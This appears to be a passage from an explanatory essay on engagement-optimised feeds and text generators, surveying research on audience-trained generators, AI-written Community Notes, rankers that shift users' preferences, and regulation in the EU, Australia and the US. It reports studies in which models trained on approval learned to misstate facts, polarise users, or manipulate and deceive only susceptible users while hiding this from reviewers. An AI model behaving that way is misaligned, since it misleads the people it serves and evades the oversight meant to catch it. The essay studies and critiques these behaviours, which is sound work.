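| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misstatements increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One post reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article said at least 78. The models also more often used populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour in social media posts.

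The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between competitive success and honesty look clearer than it is. Its "7.5% engagement boost" is Qwen's 57.5% win rate on social media minus the 50% expected by chance. The study did not measure clicks or replies. The 188.6% rise in disinformation means that about three more posts in every hundred contained it. For sales, the abstract pairs a gain from one training method with a rise in misrepresentation from the other.

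Popularity and misrepresentation also did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more popular, yet their misrepresentations rose by 40%. Some of the increase in misrepresentation may therefore come from further training of any kind. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

The simulated audience also limits what the study shows. Its members saw only the two messages, so they couldn't check a death toll against the article or stop following an account that had misled them before. El and Zou did test Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the pitches' appeal carried over to real readers. The researchers didn't run the same test for campaign statements or social media posts.

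The experiment makes it plausible that a generator can learn to misstate facts from an audience's choices alone. It also shows how little control a developer has once others can retrain its model. El and Zou needed only one pass through about a thousand items for each task. Someone who wants a larger audience could retrain an open model the same way, even if its developer had trained it to be honest.

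### When one company writes and ranks

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a similar feed. OpenAI said it was not optimising Sora's feed for time spent and would periodically ask users about their wellbeing. That is a better stated aim than engagement, but it doesn't show which results would have led staff to keep or drop a ranking change.

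A company that runs both a ranker and a generator could use the ranker's predictions as a reward to train the generator to produce posts that score well, instead of waiting for people to write them. This is only a possibility and doesn't describe how Vibes or Sora worked, since their users supplied the prompts. Combining the two systems could also serve users better. If a user wanted calm reports and nobody had posted any, the company could generate them, provided it had reliable facts to work from.

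### Notes that have to please both sides

Community Notes rewards writers for winning approval from raters who usually disagree, rather than for reach. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. The team, which included X staff, also proposed training the models on those ratings. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft, combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and reward the writing model for a high score. Unlike the usual training on approval, this would require approval from raters on both sides.

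X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these writers, which their own team at X runs. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on Community Notes data, then research the post and draft notes. Other models reject weak drafts, and a separate model deletes published notes that get poor early ratings.

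In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. The number of helpful notes per day from all writers, human and AI, grew by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people write. That is probably true of many posts, but X's AI writer often posts a note before volunteers do, and some of them might otherwise have written one.

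An outside test had more mixed results. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 by people on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

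Li and Bakker report that the AI notes did better across the political spectrum. But in one of their analyses, the advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters who criticised AI notes were more likely to say that no note was needed, often because the writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes and revised them based on raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) found that revision made these joint notes more helpful, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The joint notes had a median of five raters, fewer than the other two kinds. They also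 tended to be on posts that had no other note, and those posts may have been harder to correct.

### Writing for the raters

Li and colleagues warned in their proposal about "helpfulness hacking", in which a writer trained on ratings learns to produce notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong. Whether this happens depends on how well raters spot errors. Suppose 5% of a writer's drafts contain an error that makes them more convincing, and raters approve these drafts twice as often as accurate ones. If the next version of the writer learns only from approved notes, 9.5% of its drafts will contain such an error, and after two more rounds about 30% will. But if raters notice the errors and approve faulty drafts half as often as accurate ones, the share falls to 2.6% after one round.

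Neither Miller's team nor Li and Bakker had independent experts check the notes' facts, so their main results can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Some evidence is encouraging. The websites that Li and Bakker's AI writer cited had better records for accuracy than those people cited (3.5 versus 3.2 on a five-point scale), though a good source may not support the sentence that cites it. Among raters who found fault with a note, similar shares called the AI notes (24.0%) and the human notes (22.6%) incorrect. Li and Bakker also hadn't trained their writer on ratings, so their results are weak evidence about a writer trained on them, as one of X's is.

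X lets AI writers with higher hit rates publish more notes. It calculates a writer's hit rate by subtracting its unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and dividing by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting volunteers' time, but it also means that most notes will soon be written in whatever style wins approval. Li and colleagues expected that style to be bland, and suggested also rewarding writers for novelty.

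Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, warned that people could also exploit the system deliberately by training models to favour a narrative subtly "while appearing neutral", as The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports. Such an attack could have a wide reach because a few writers produce many of the notes. Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight bots were writing half of X's notes.

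The reward for agreement may also steer writers away from the posts that most need correcting. X's writer skips posts that seem unlikely to get a helpful note, and raters have trouble agreeing on partisan claims. In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the builder of an election bot reports that an accurate, neutrally worded correction doesn't guarantee raters' approval. In October 2026, the watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the midterm elections. Only 13 carried a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The count doesn't show whether writers had skipped the other posts or raters had failed to agree on notes about them. Faster writers would help with skipped posts, but disputed notes would still need approval from people who disagree about the election.

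## Systems that change what their users want

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that is caused by the system serving her. Suppose the woman on X says she wants calm news, but after a year of provocative posts she finds calm reports dull and tells a survey that her feed is just right. Her clicks and survey answers now match her feed, but they would match whether X had learned what she wanted or changed it. When a preference shift is possible, satisfying a user's preferences doesn't show that the system serves her well.

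Chatbots raise the same difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

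### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that this already happens on social media. In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he writes that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable. He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that these algorithms aren't "particularly intelligent", yet have more power over what people take in than any dictator has had.

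In theory, a system rewarded for engagement over time can gain by changing its users, if it is able to. But the claims that deployed rankers have found such changes, and that politics has suffered as a result, need evidence. The forum post accepts the theory but questions whether it describes current systems. It argues that changing people is hard, so any gain from doing so would probably be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

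The author also distinguishes a change in preferences from a change in information. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel and she then watches all its videos, her behaviour has changed, but she may have wanted such videos all along. Russell's emphasis on predictability needs qualifying, because a user who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to X, which profits from users who reliably engage.

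### When it pays to change someone's tastes

Suppose a ranker can show a user ordinary or provocative posts. Each ordinary post gets 0.5 units of engagement. The first provocative post gets only 0.3, but it changes her tastes, so each later provocative post gets 0.7.

| Posts counted | All ordinary | All provocative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

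A ranker that looks one step ahead chooses an ordinary post every time. One that maximises the total over three steps chooses the provocative path, which totals 1.7, over ordinary posts, which total 1.5. Nobody has to program it to change her tastes, because doing so produces the higher total.

Systems that plan ahead often give later engagement less weight. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the provocative path has the higher weighted total over three steps when 0.3 + 0.7γ + 0.7γ² is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ², which happens when γ is above about 0.62.

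Carroll, Foote and their co-authors prove a more general result for a simplified user who can change permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the best average engagement after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. Any engagement lost in causing the change doesn't affect the long-run average because the loss occurs only once.

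Planning ahead can also prevent harm. Clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users trust the feed less, so a ranker that optimizes only the next step may promote it when one that plans further ahead would not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No choice of horizon, then, protects users from every kind of influence.

### A ranker that learned to polarise

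In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a ranker with this kind of incentive. The ranker made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and learned by trial and error which choices earned the most clicks. A "strong left" user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 0.1 for any other. Seeing articles from the other side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 0.75.

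The trained ranker first showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, though they rarely clicked on these. For the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it showed them what they liked. It also used this strategy on users with preferences that hadn't appeared in training.

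The researchers built into the simulation a rule that opposing articles polarise people. They based it on studies of real social media users but simplified it greatly, so the result shows only that a ranker can discover and use such a rule where one exists. A much cruder program, which showed random articles for a while and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a harmless one was available. The similar number of clicks also suggests that a company might lose little engagement by ruling out the polarising strategy.

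They call this behaviour "user tampering". Tampering is "learnable" if a ranker can affect users' opinions in a way that would raise its reward. A trained ranker "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it would make a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if its recommendations had no effect on users. Exploiting tampering can be welcome, as when a music service plays a newcomer easy jazz so that she will later enjoy more difficult records.

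### What if rankers don't plan?

X's formula adds up predictions of what a user will do with a post now, so it doesn't select posts for how they might change the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that rankers have traditionally worked this way, though training for long-term engagement is becoming more common. The forum post cites a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. But Russell's passage is about systems that maximise clicks, and a system that maximises only the next click isn't rewarded for changing what a user does later.

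Selection can favour rankers that influence their users even when no ranker plans to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of effect with simple programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered a program's immediate reward by 0.5 but raised its reward at the next step by 1. Programs trained only on their immediate reward almost always learned to defect. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Large groups trained this way often learned to cooperate. The programs still weren't planning, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher rewards when the researchers chose which to copy.

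The team also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic. Selection made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. It increased this change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it among less accurate ones.

An A/B test is also a form of selection. Suppose X tests two sets of weights, one that leads to the ordinary posts in the example and one that leads to the provocative ones. X keeps the first set if it compares engagement after one post, but the second if it compares engagement after three. This happens although both rankers look only one step ahead, and even if no employee knows why the second set did better.

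This reply shows that influence without planning is possible, but the comparison with A/B tests has limits. Krueger and his co-authors repeatedly copied the inner workings of whole programs, while a company compares a few settings that its staff chose. An A/B test can select for influence only if one of those settings happens to change users enough for the test to detect, and many tests last only a week or two. Shorter tests would make such selection less likely but would also miss more slow harms.

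Krueger and colleagues suggest moving programs between environments so that none benefits from changes it has caused. A platform could do this by moving users between test groups. The method worked in the simple cooperation test but not in the news simulation. Moving users would also make slow harms hard to trace to a particular ranker.

### How far audits support the claim

To support Russell's claim in full, researchers would have to show that a feed changed what people wanted, that the change made them more engaged, and that training or testing favoured the ranker for this reason. Most audits don't test these things. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* measured what Twitter's ranker selected and how people felt immediately afterwards. A study described by Stanford HAI found a mismatch between users' values and their feeds. This doesn't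 show that either had changed, although Stanford HAI writes that X's algorithm drifts further from what users care about as it gets better at interpreting their behaviour.

The seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier's team is the best evidence that rankers can have a lasting influence on people, because users who switched to the ranked feed followed different accounts and changed some of their opinions. It doesn't show that these changes made users easier to predict, or that X's ranker promoted conservative posts because of their effect on readers rather than their popularity. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors wrote that the degree of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured", and these audits haven't measured it either.

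Tastes can also appear to change because some users leave. If the woman on X quits and only people who enjoy arguments stay, the average user becomes more engaged by provocations, though nobody's tastes have changed. In Krueger's news simulation, the recommender usually ended up with a single type of user. Researchers therefore have to follow the same people over time, including those who quit.

Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* argues that studies in this area reach conflicting conclusions partly because they define their terms differently. It proposes that researchers track what a feed shows, what users engage with and what they think, and how each affects the others. Researchers can't infer what users think from what they see and engage with. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, a researcher describes a 17-year-old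 whose feed was full of posts about school proms, but who didn't think it had changed how she felt about prom. She may be wrong, but a narrower feed doesn't by itself show that a user's tastes have narrowed.

A platform could test Russell's claim by assigning people to different rankers for several months and occasionally showing everyone the same random sample of posts. If he is right, the responses of people with an engagement-ranked feed to that sample should become easier to predict, and they should engage with it more. The platform could test the reply about selection by comparing rankers that won long A/B tests with rankers that won short ones.

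### Penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and their colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new ranker would change users' preferences before launching it. The researchers train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts each user's next preferences from her history. They then use the model to simulate her response to the new ranker. The model predicts what she would choose from the ranker's first set of posts, updates its estimate of her preferences, and repeats this for the next set.

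The company also needs a standard for unwanted change. The researchers compare a user's current preferences with her initial ones and with those she would have developed if shown randomly chosen items. They call the changes under random items "natural" shifts. The ranker then maximises the sum of how engaging its choices are by her current, initial and "natural" preferences. A ranker that drastically changed her preferences would score well by the current ones and badly by the other two.

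They tested this on simulated users, whom they had designed to be more predictable when they had certain tastes.

| Ranker | Current tastes | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon ranker got the most engagement by moving people to tastes their earlier selves would have disliked. The one-step ranker also shifted their tastes, though less. With the penalty, the long-horizon ranker mostly avoided this, but it lost about 30% of its engagement, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company would not. The loss was about 8% compared with the one-step ranker, which is closer to what X uses.

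A penalty also has to be large enough. In the example with ordinary and provocative posts, suppose the ranker gives equal weight to the user's current and initial tastes, and her initial tastes value every provocative post at 0.3. Over three steps, provocative posts now score 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6 and ordinary ones 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0, so the ranker chooses ordinary posts, as it would over any number of steps. But if her current tastes value each provocative post after the first at 0.8 instead of 0.7, provocative posts score higher over six or more steps.

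The method is harder to use on real people, whose preferences nobody can observe directly. Even in the simulation, the learned model overestimated one unpenalised ranker's total over the three measures, predicting 7.17 when the true total was 3.36, though it still scored that ranker below the penalised one. The "natural" standard is also rather artificial, because a random selection of X's posts would include spam and languages the user can't read. What she came to like after months of seeing such posts would hardly be what she would have liked without X.

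### Initial, current or final preferences

Even if a company could predict every change perfectly, it would have to decide which of a user's preferences count. The table applies three standards to three posts from the earlier example, again assuming that the user initially values every provocative post at 0.3.

| Preferences that count | Three ordinary posts | Three provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
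| Initial, before any posts | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Current, at each post | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Final, after all the posts | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Using the user's final preferences leaves the most room for manipulation, because the changed user then judges everything, including the post that changed her. Even a single provocative post scores 0.7 by this standard, against 0.5 for an ordinary one. Using her initial preferences seems safest in this example, but every number in the table would be the same if the provocative posts were instead poems that she found hard at first and came to love. Her initial preferences would then keep her from something she would be glad to have learned to enjoy.

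Carroll and colleagues find other problems with following a person's initial preferences. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he became a believer. If a system first learns Bob's preferences after he has become one, following them means keeping him a believer and winning him back if he starts to doubt, so the system can still change what he wants. Asking him again wouldn't help while he still believed. Carroll and colleagues also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into it and keep him there, however miserable he became.

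The researchers compare eight standards, and each either permits influence that people might object to or is too cautious. Designers could pick the "correct" preferences themselves, but would then have to defend their choice. The researchers' most cautious proposal allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the user could come to have. If the user would see ordinary posts without the system, this rules out the poetry as well as the provocations.

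This analysis makes a strong case against any formula that looks only at how much each version of a person likes the outcome, but it doesn't show that designers can never tell good influence from bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein told the Harvard Gazette that manipulation is influence that "fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". By this definition, whether influence is manipulative depends on how it changes a person. A platform could offer to introduce the user to poetry and let her refuse, which is quite different from slipping provocations into her feed because they will benefit the platform later. Carroll and his co-authors are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

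### Text generators that target and persuade

Text generators are usually trained on human comparisons. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors say this is close to the final standard, because people judge an answer after reading it. By then the answer may already have flattered them or hidden something from them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained text generators on feedback from simulated users, such as thumbs-up ratings. The generators reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the generators learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

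An example shows why training would favour manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose 60% of users approve of an honest answer, while a manipulative answer wins approval from 95% of susceptible users but only 30% of the rest. If 2% of users are susceptible, manipulating everyone lowers approval to 31.3%, while manipulating only the susceptible raises it to 60.7%. The company would see slightly happier users. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would on average see only two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

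These users were simulated, so the study can't show how often real chatbots do this. Winning someone's approval in a conversation also isn't the same as lastingly changing what she wants. But the result is a reason to check separately how a chatbot treats vulnerable people, because averages over all users can hide the behavior.

There is better evidence that text generators can change people's minds when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and co-authors, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

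The experts then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost, and could tie only when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from supplying more information faster. This is less worrying than exploiting people's weaknesses, and someone who changes her mind because of accurate information may have good reason to. But she can't check claims as fast as the AI produces them, so she has to trust that they are true.

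The systems in these experiments were instructed to persuade. A chatbot trained on approval has no such instruction, but it could learn to persuade if people who come to agree with it give it better ratings. Developers could check for this by asking users their opinions before and after ordinary conversations and seeing whether those opinions move in the direction that earns more approval.

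## Whose values count, and who can change the objective

Even if X knew which of a user's preferences to follow, it would still have to decide how much they count against other people's. Suppose a man asks X for more posts attacking immigrants. The posts are insulting but legal, and some immigrants use X too. He could decide whether X shows him more of these posts, or the decision could fall to a community he belongs to, a representative panel, the company or the law.

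### The user decides

A user knows why he is asking for certain posts, but X usually doesn't. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which some people wanted to avoid unreliable content, while others wanted to see the misinformation their relatives were reading so that they could discuss it with them. Similarly, someone who asks to see posts attacking immigrants may be a volunteer who replies to them, or an immigrant who wants to know what his neighbours are reading. User control also takes power away from the company. Anika Wells, Australia's communications minister, said of people's feeds in the Australian Government's *Doorstop, Canberra* that "it should be their choice, not big tech's choice".

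But suppose the man simply enjoys the posts. If X shows him more of them, their authors gain a reader and a reason to write more. Immigrants can hide such posts from their own feeds, but their settings don't affect his feed or how he treats them when he replies to them. The woman's request for calm news doesn't harm others in these ways, so following her wishes is much easier to defend than following his.

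User control also takes effort. Few people use most feed controls, and many more keep a setting that a company has switched on than switch it on themselves. Whoever picks the default therefore decides for most users, however many controls a platform offers. In The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, the software engineering professor Rashina Hoda worries that social media encourages an "inertia" that leaves people passive. Emily Weinstein, who studies how young people use technology, told the Harvard Gazette that responsibility can't rest on young people alone, because they face designs that exploit their vulnerabilities.

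### Communities and panels

Mastodon, a social network of separately run servers, lets each server set its own moderation rules. A community may understand its members better than a central office does. Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors cite reports that platforms treated minority users' posts as hate speech because the posts repeated insults used against those users. A server run by immigrants would be less likely to make this mistake. But the man could join a server whose members share his hostility, and they could grant his request without asking anyone it affects.

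A representative panel might include some of those people, but if 5% of users are immigrants, a panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none. A panel of 1,000 would include about 50 immigrants, who could still lose every majority vote.

Developers of text generators have tried requiring broader agreement. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Their paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes how software grouped people who voted alike and the team kept rules with broad support across the groups. A model trained on these rules showed less social bias than one trained on rules Anthropic had written, and did about as well at language and maths.

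The method protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form a group. It also leaves out whatever the groups can't agree on. The groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, which is the question the man's request raises, so neither position became a rule. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec and changed some passages. In both cases, the company decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

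### Who gets to steer

Some goals need a decision that covers everyone's feed. Suppose most people want a less hostile public debate, but each also enjoys posts that attack the other side. If everyone sets their own feed, they will get a debate that few want. A platform or lawmakers could instead set a shared objective that takes account of the immigrants as well as the man.

The objection is that a company or government could use the same power to steer opinion. A ranker that demotes attacks on immigrants could also demote criticism of immigration policy, perhaps after someone changes a single sentence in a language model's prompt, and users would struggle to notice. Jahanbakhsh's team cites complaints that platforms have removed fairly harmless posts, bent their rules in prominent cases and failed to act in serious ones. Governments face similar suspicion. When Australia proposed new rules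 for feeds, the opposition called them a "digital duty of control" (Cove, *Anthony Albanese social media laws spark clash*).

This is a serious objection, but keeping the current system doesn't avoid it. X already favours some values over others, and in 2023 its ranked feed shifted some users' political opinions, though nobody voted for that. Steering is easier to resist if the objective is public, narrow and open to outside checks. The decision could also be divided. The law could forbid threats, a public process could limit what platforms promote, and users could choose within those limits. The man could then follow and read accounts that insult immigrants, but X wouldn't show him similar posts from accounts he doesn't follow.

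Deciding where to put the limit would still be difficult. Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors propose a cap on how far users can shift a value, and would set it by democratic methods. But if the cap depended on what the whole population asks for, it would rise when many people made the same request as the man, which is when immigrants would most need its protection.

### Why companies keep the objective they have

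A company may know of a better objective and not adopt it. Advertising is one reason. In the model of impulsive and reflective selves, a visit of five posts could be worth 10 to the user, while a visit of ten posts is worth only 5. If the platform shows an advertisement after every fifth post, the ten-post visit earns the platform twice as much.

Competition raises the cost of changing the objective alone. Suppose two rival platforms each earn 10 with engagement ranking. If both adopt a better objective, people spend slightly less time on each, and both earn 9.7. If only one does, some of its users drift to the other, and it earns 9.0 while its rival earns 10.5. Each platform earns more by keeping engagement ranking, whatever the other does. The companies also have no reason to agree to change together, because both would earn less and the benefit would go to their users. A law that bound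 both would reduce each platform's cost of changing from 1.0 to 0.3.

These numbers are invented, but people do move between platforms. People who stopped using Facebook as part of the 2020 experiment spent about three-quarters of the time this freed up on other apps.

Some better objectives might increase use in the long run, as the experiments with quality at Facebook and YouTube suggest. But a manager who sees use fall after two weeks has a reason to cancel the change, and may have moved to another job before the gain appears. Jahanbakhsh's team acknowledges that platforms often decide what to launch mainly by its effect on engagement. Chatbot companies face similar pressure, as OpenAI's goal of raising daily users by 5% showed.

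### Rankers built by outsiders

If a company won't change its objective, users could get their ranking from someone else. Bluesky's custom feeds already work this way. When a user opens one, a server run by the feed's builder sends Bluesky a list of post identifiers, in the order the builder chose. Bluesky then fetches the posts and leaves out any it has taken down, so it still controls what may appear.

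A feed builder who sells no advertising has little incentive to keep people scrolling. But servers cost money, and builders who sell advertising to pay for them would have that incentive again. Users also have to find a feed they like and trust its builder, so the default feed still matters.

Outside ranking does little to help the immigrants in the example. On Bluesky, someone could build the man exactly the feed he wants, limited only by Bluesky's moderation. On X, outsiders mostly have to use browser extensions, which can't change the feed in X's phone app. A law could require large platforms to open all their posts to outside rankers, but it would also need to protect the data of people who never chose those rankers.

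### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to wellbeing and public debate. According to analysts cited by The Straits Times, platforms got around the feed requirement by, for example, making the option hard to find.

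The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has recently begun examining how feeds are designed. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features of TikTok such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". This state closely resembles the impulsive self that moves to the next post without deciding to. In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, including their personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

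On 6 November the Commission went further and preliminarily found TikTok's ranker itself in breach. It said the "For You" feed can lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. The most specific charge, reported in Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile*, is that the ranker puts viewing time ahead of a user's request to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos and rely more on explicit preferences, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). A senior official admitted that the EU was targeting the company's engagement-based business model.

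These suggestions would help someone who presses "not interested" and keeps getting the same videos, but not a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. They would also give the man more of what he wants. Dropping viewing time would leave likes and comments in place, which are flawed too.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, and can defend itself before the Commission decides. The Commission may find it easier to show that TikTok did a poor job of assessing and reducing the risks than to show that the feed made people ill, since research on social media and adolescent wellbeing has produced mixed results.

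If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine could be about $11 billion. Even the maximum fine might be less than a company would lose by switching to a better ranker. If the switch cost 2% of revenue every year, the loss over five years would be 10% of a year's revenue. But the DSA also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a company fails to comply with a decision, and at that rate the penalties would cost more than the switch.

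### Australia

In September 2026, Australia proposed letting people opt out of algorithmic feeds, and its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. Under the "My Feed, My Way" initiative, platforms will have to notify users that they can choose between personalised recommendations and posts from accounts they follow. The choice is for people over 16, and the law takes effect 12 months after it passed, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*. Companies that break the law face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher, and people can sue them for harm.

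Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* notes that the September draft didn't mention the feed choice directly. The government apparently planned to rely on the minister's power to require "user empowerment tools", so much could depend on later rules. Most experts who spoke to The Straits Times would have preferred the recommended feed to be off by default, though they expected a fierce backlash from companies. An academic quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* says that people who opt out of the feed can't opt out of profiling, and also wants limits on what ranking systems may optimize for, which an off switch doesn't provide.

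The government presents the law as a transfer of power to users. "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them," said Anthony Albanese, the prime minister. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship", according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). His objection is weak against the feed choice, which doesn't require platforms to promote particular opinions, but stronger against the duty to prevent harm, because the government has to say what counts as harmful. In Albanese and Wells, *My feed, My Way*, the government's examples of content that services must keep from under-18s include posts that promote "hostile ideas about women", though an adult who asks for insults about immigrants would probably still get them.

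### The United States

US pressure on platforms has come mostly from courts and states and focused on minors. In March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube over designs that endangered young people, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to change how its platforms work for them. Business Standard's *Australia targets social media algorithms in its crackdown on Big Tech* (2026) reports that Meta also agreed that month to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states and to limit how long young people can scroll. In September TikTok settled with Alabama for at least $100 million and agreed to time limits for teenagers.

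More than a dozen US states have passed laws on minors' access to social media, according to The Straits Times' *Three in five Americans favour stronger oversight of social media companies*. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group backed by Meta, TikTok and others, has challenged state laws as violations of free speech. As of August, Congress had not passed a law to protect children on social media.

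Free-speech protections could also limit what American laws can require of feeds for adults. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform that selects posts by its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court left open whether this applies to a ranker that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that ranked by stated values might therefore have stronger protection against regulation than one that ranked purely by engagement.

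### Would a chronological feed help?

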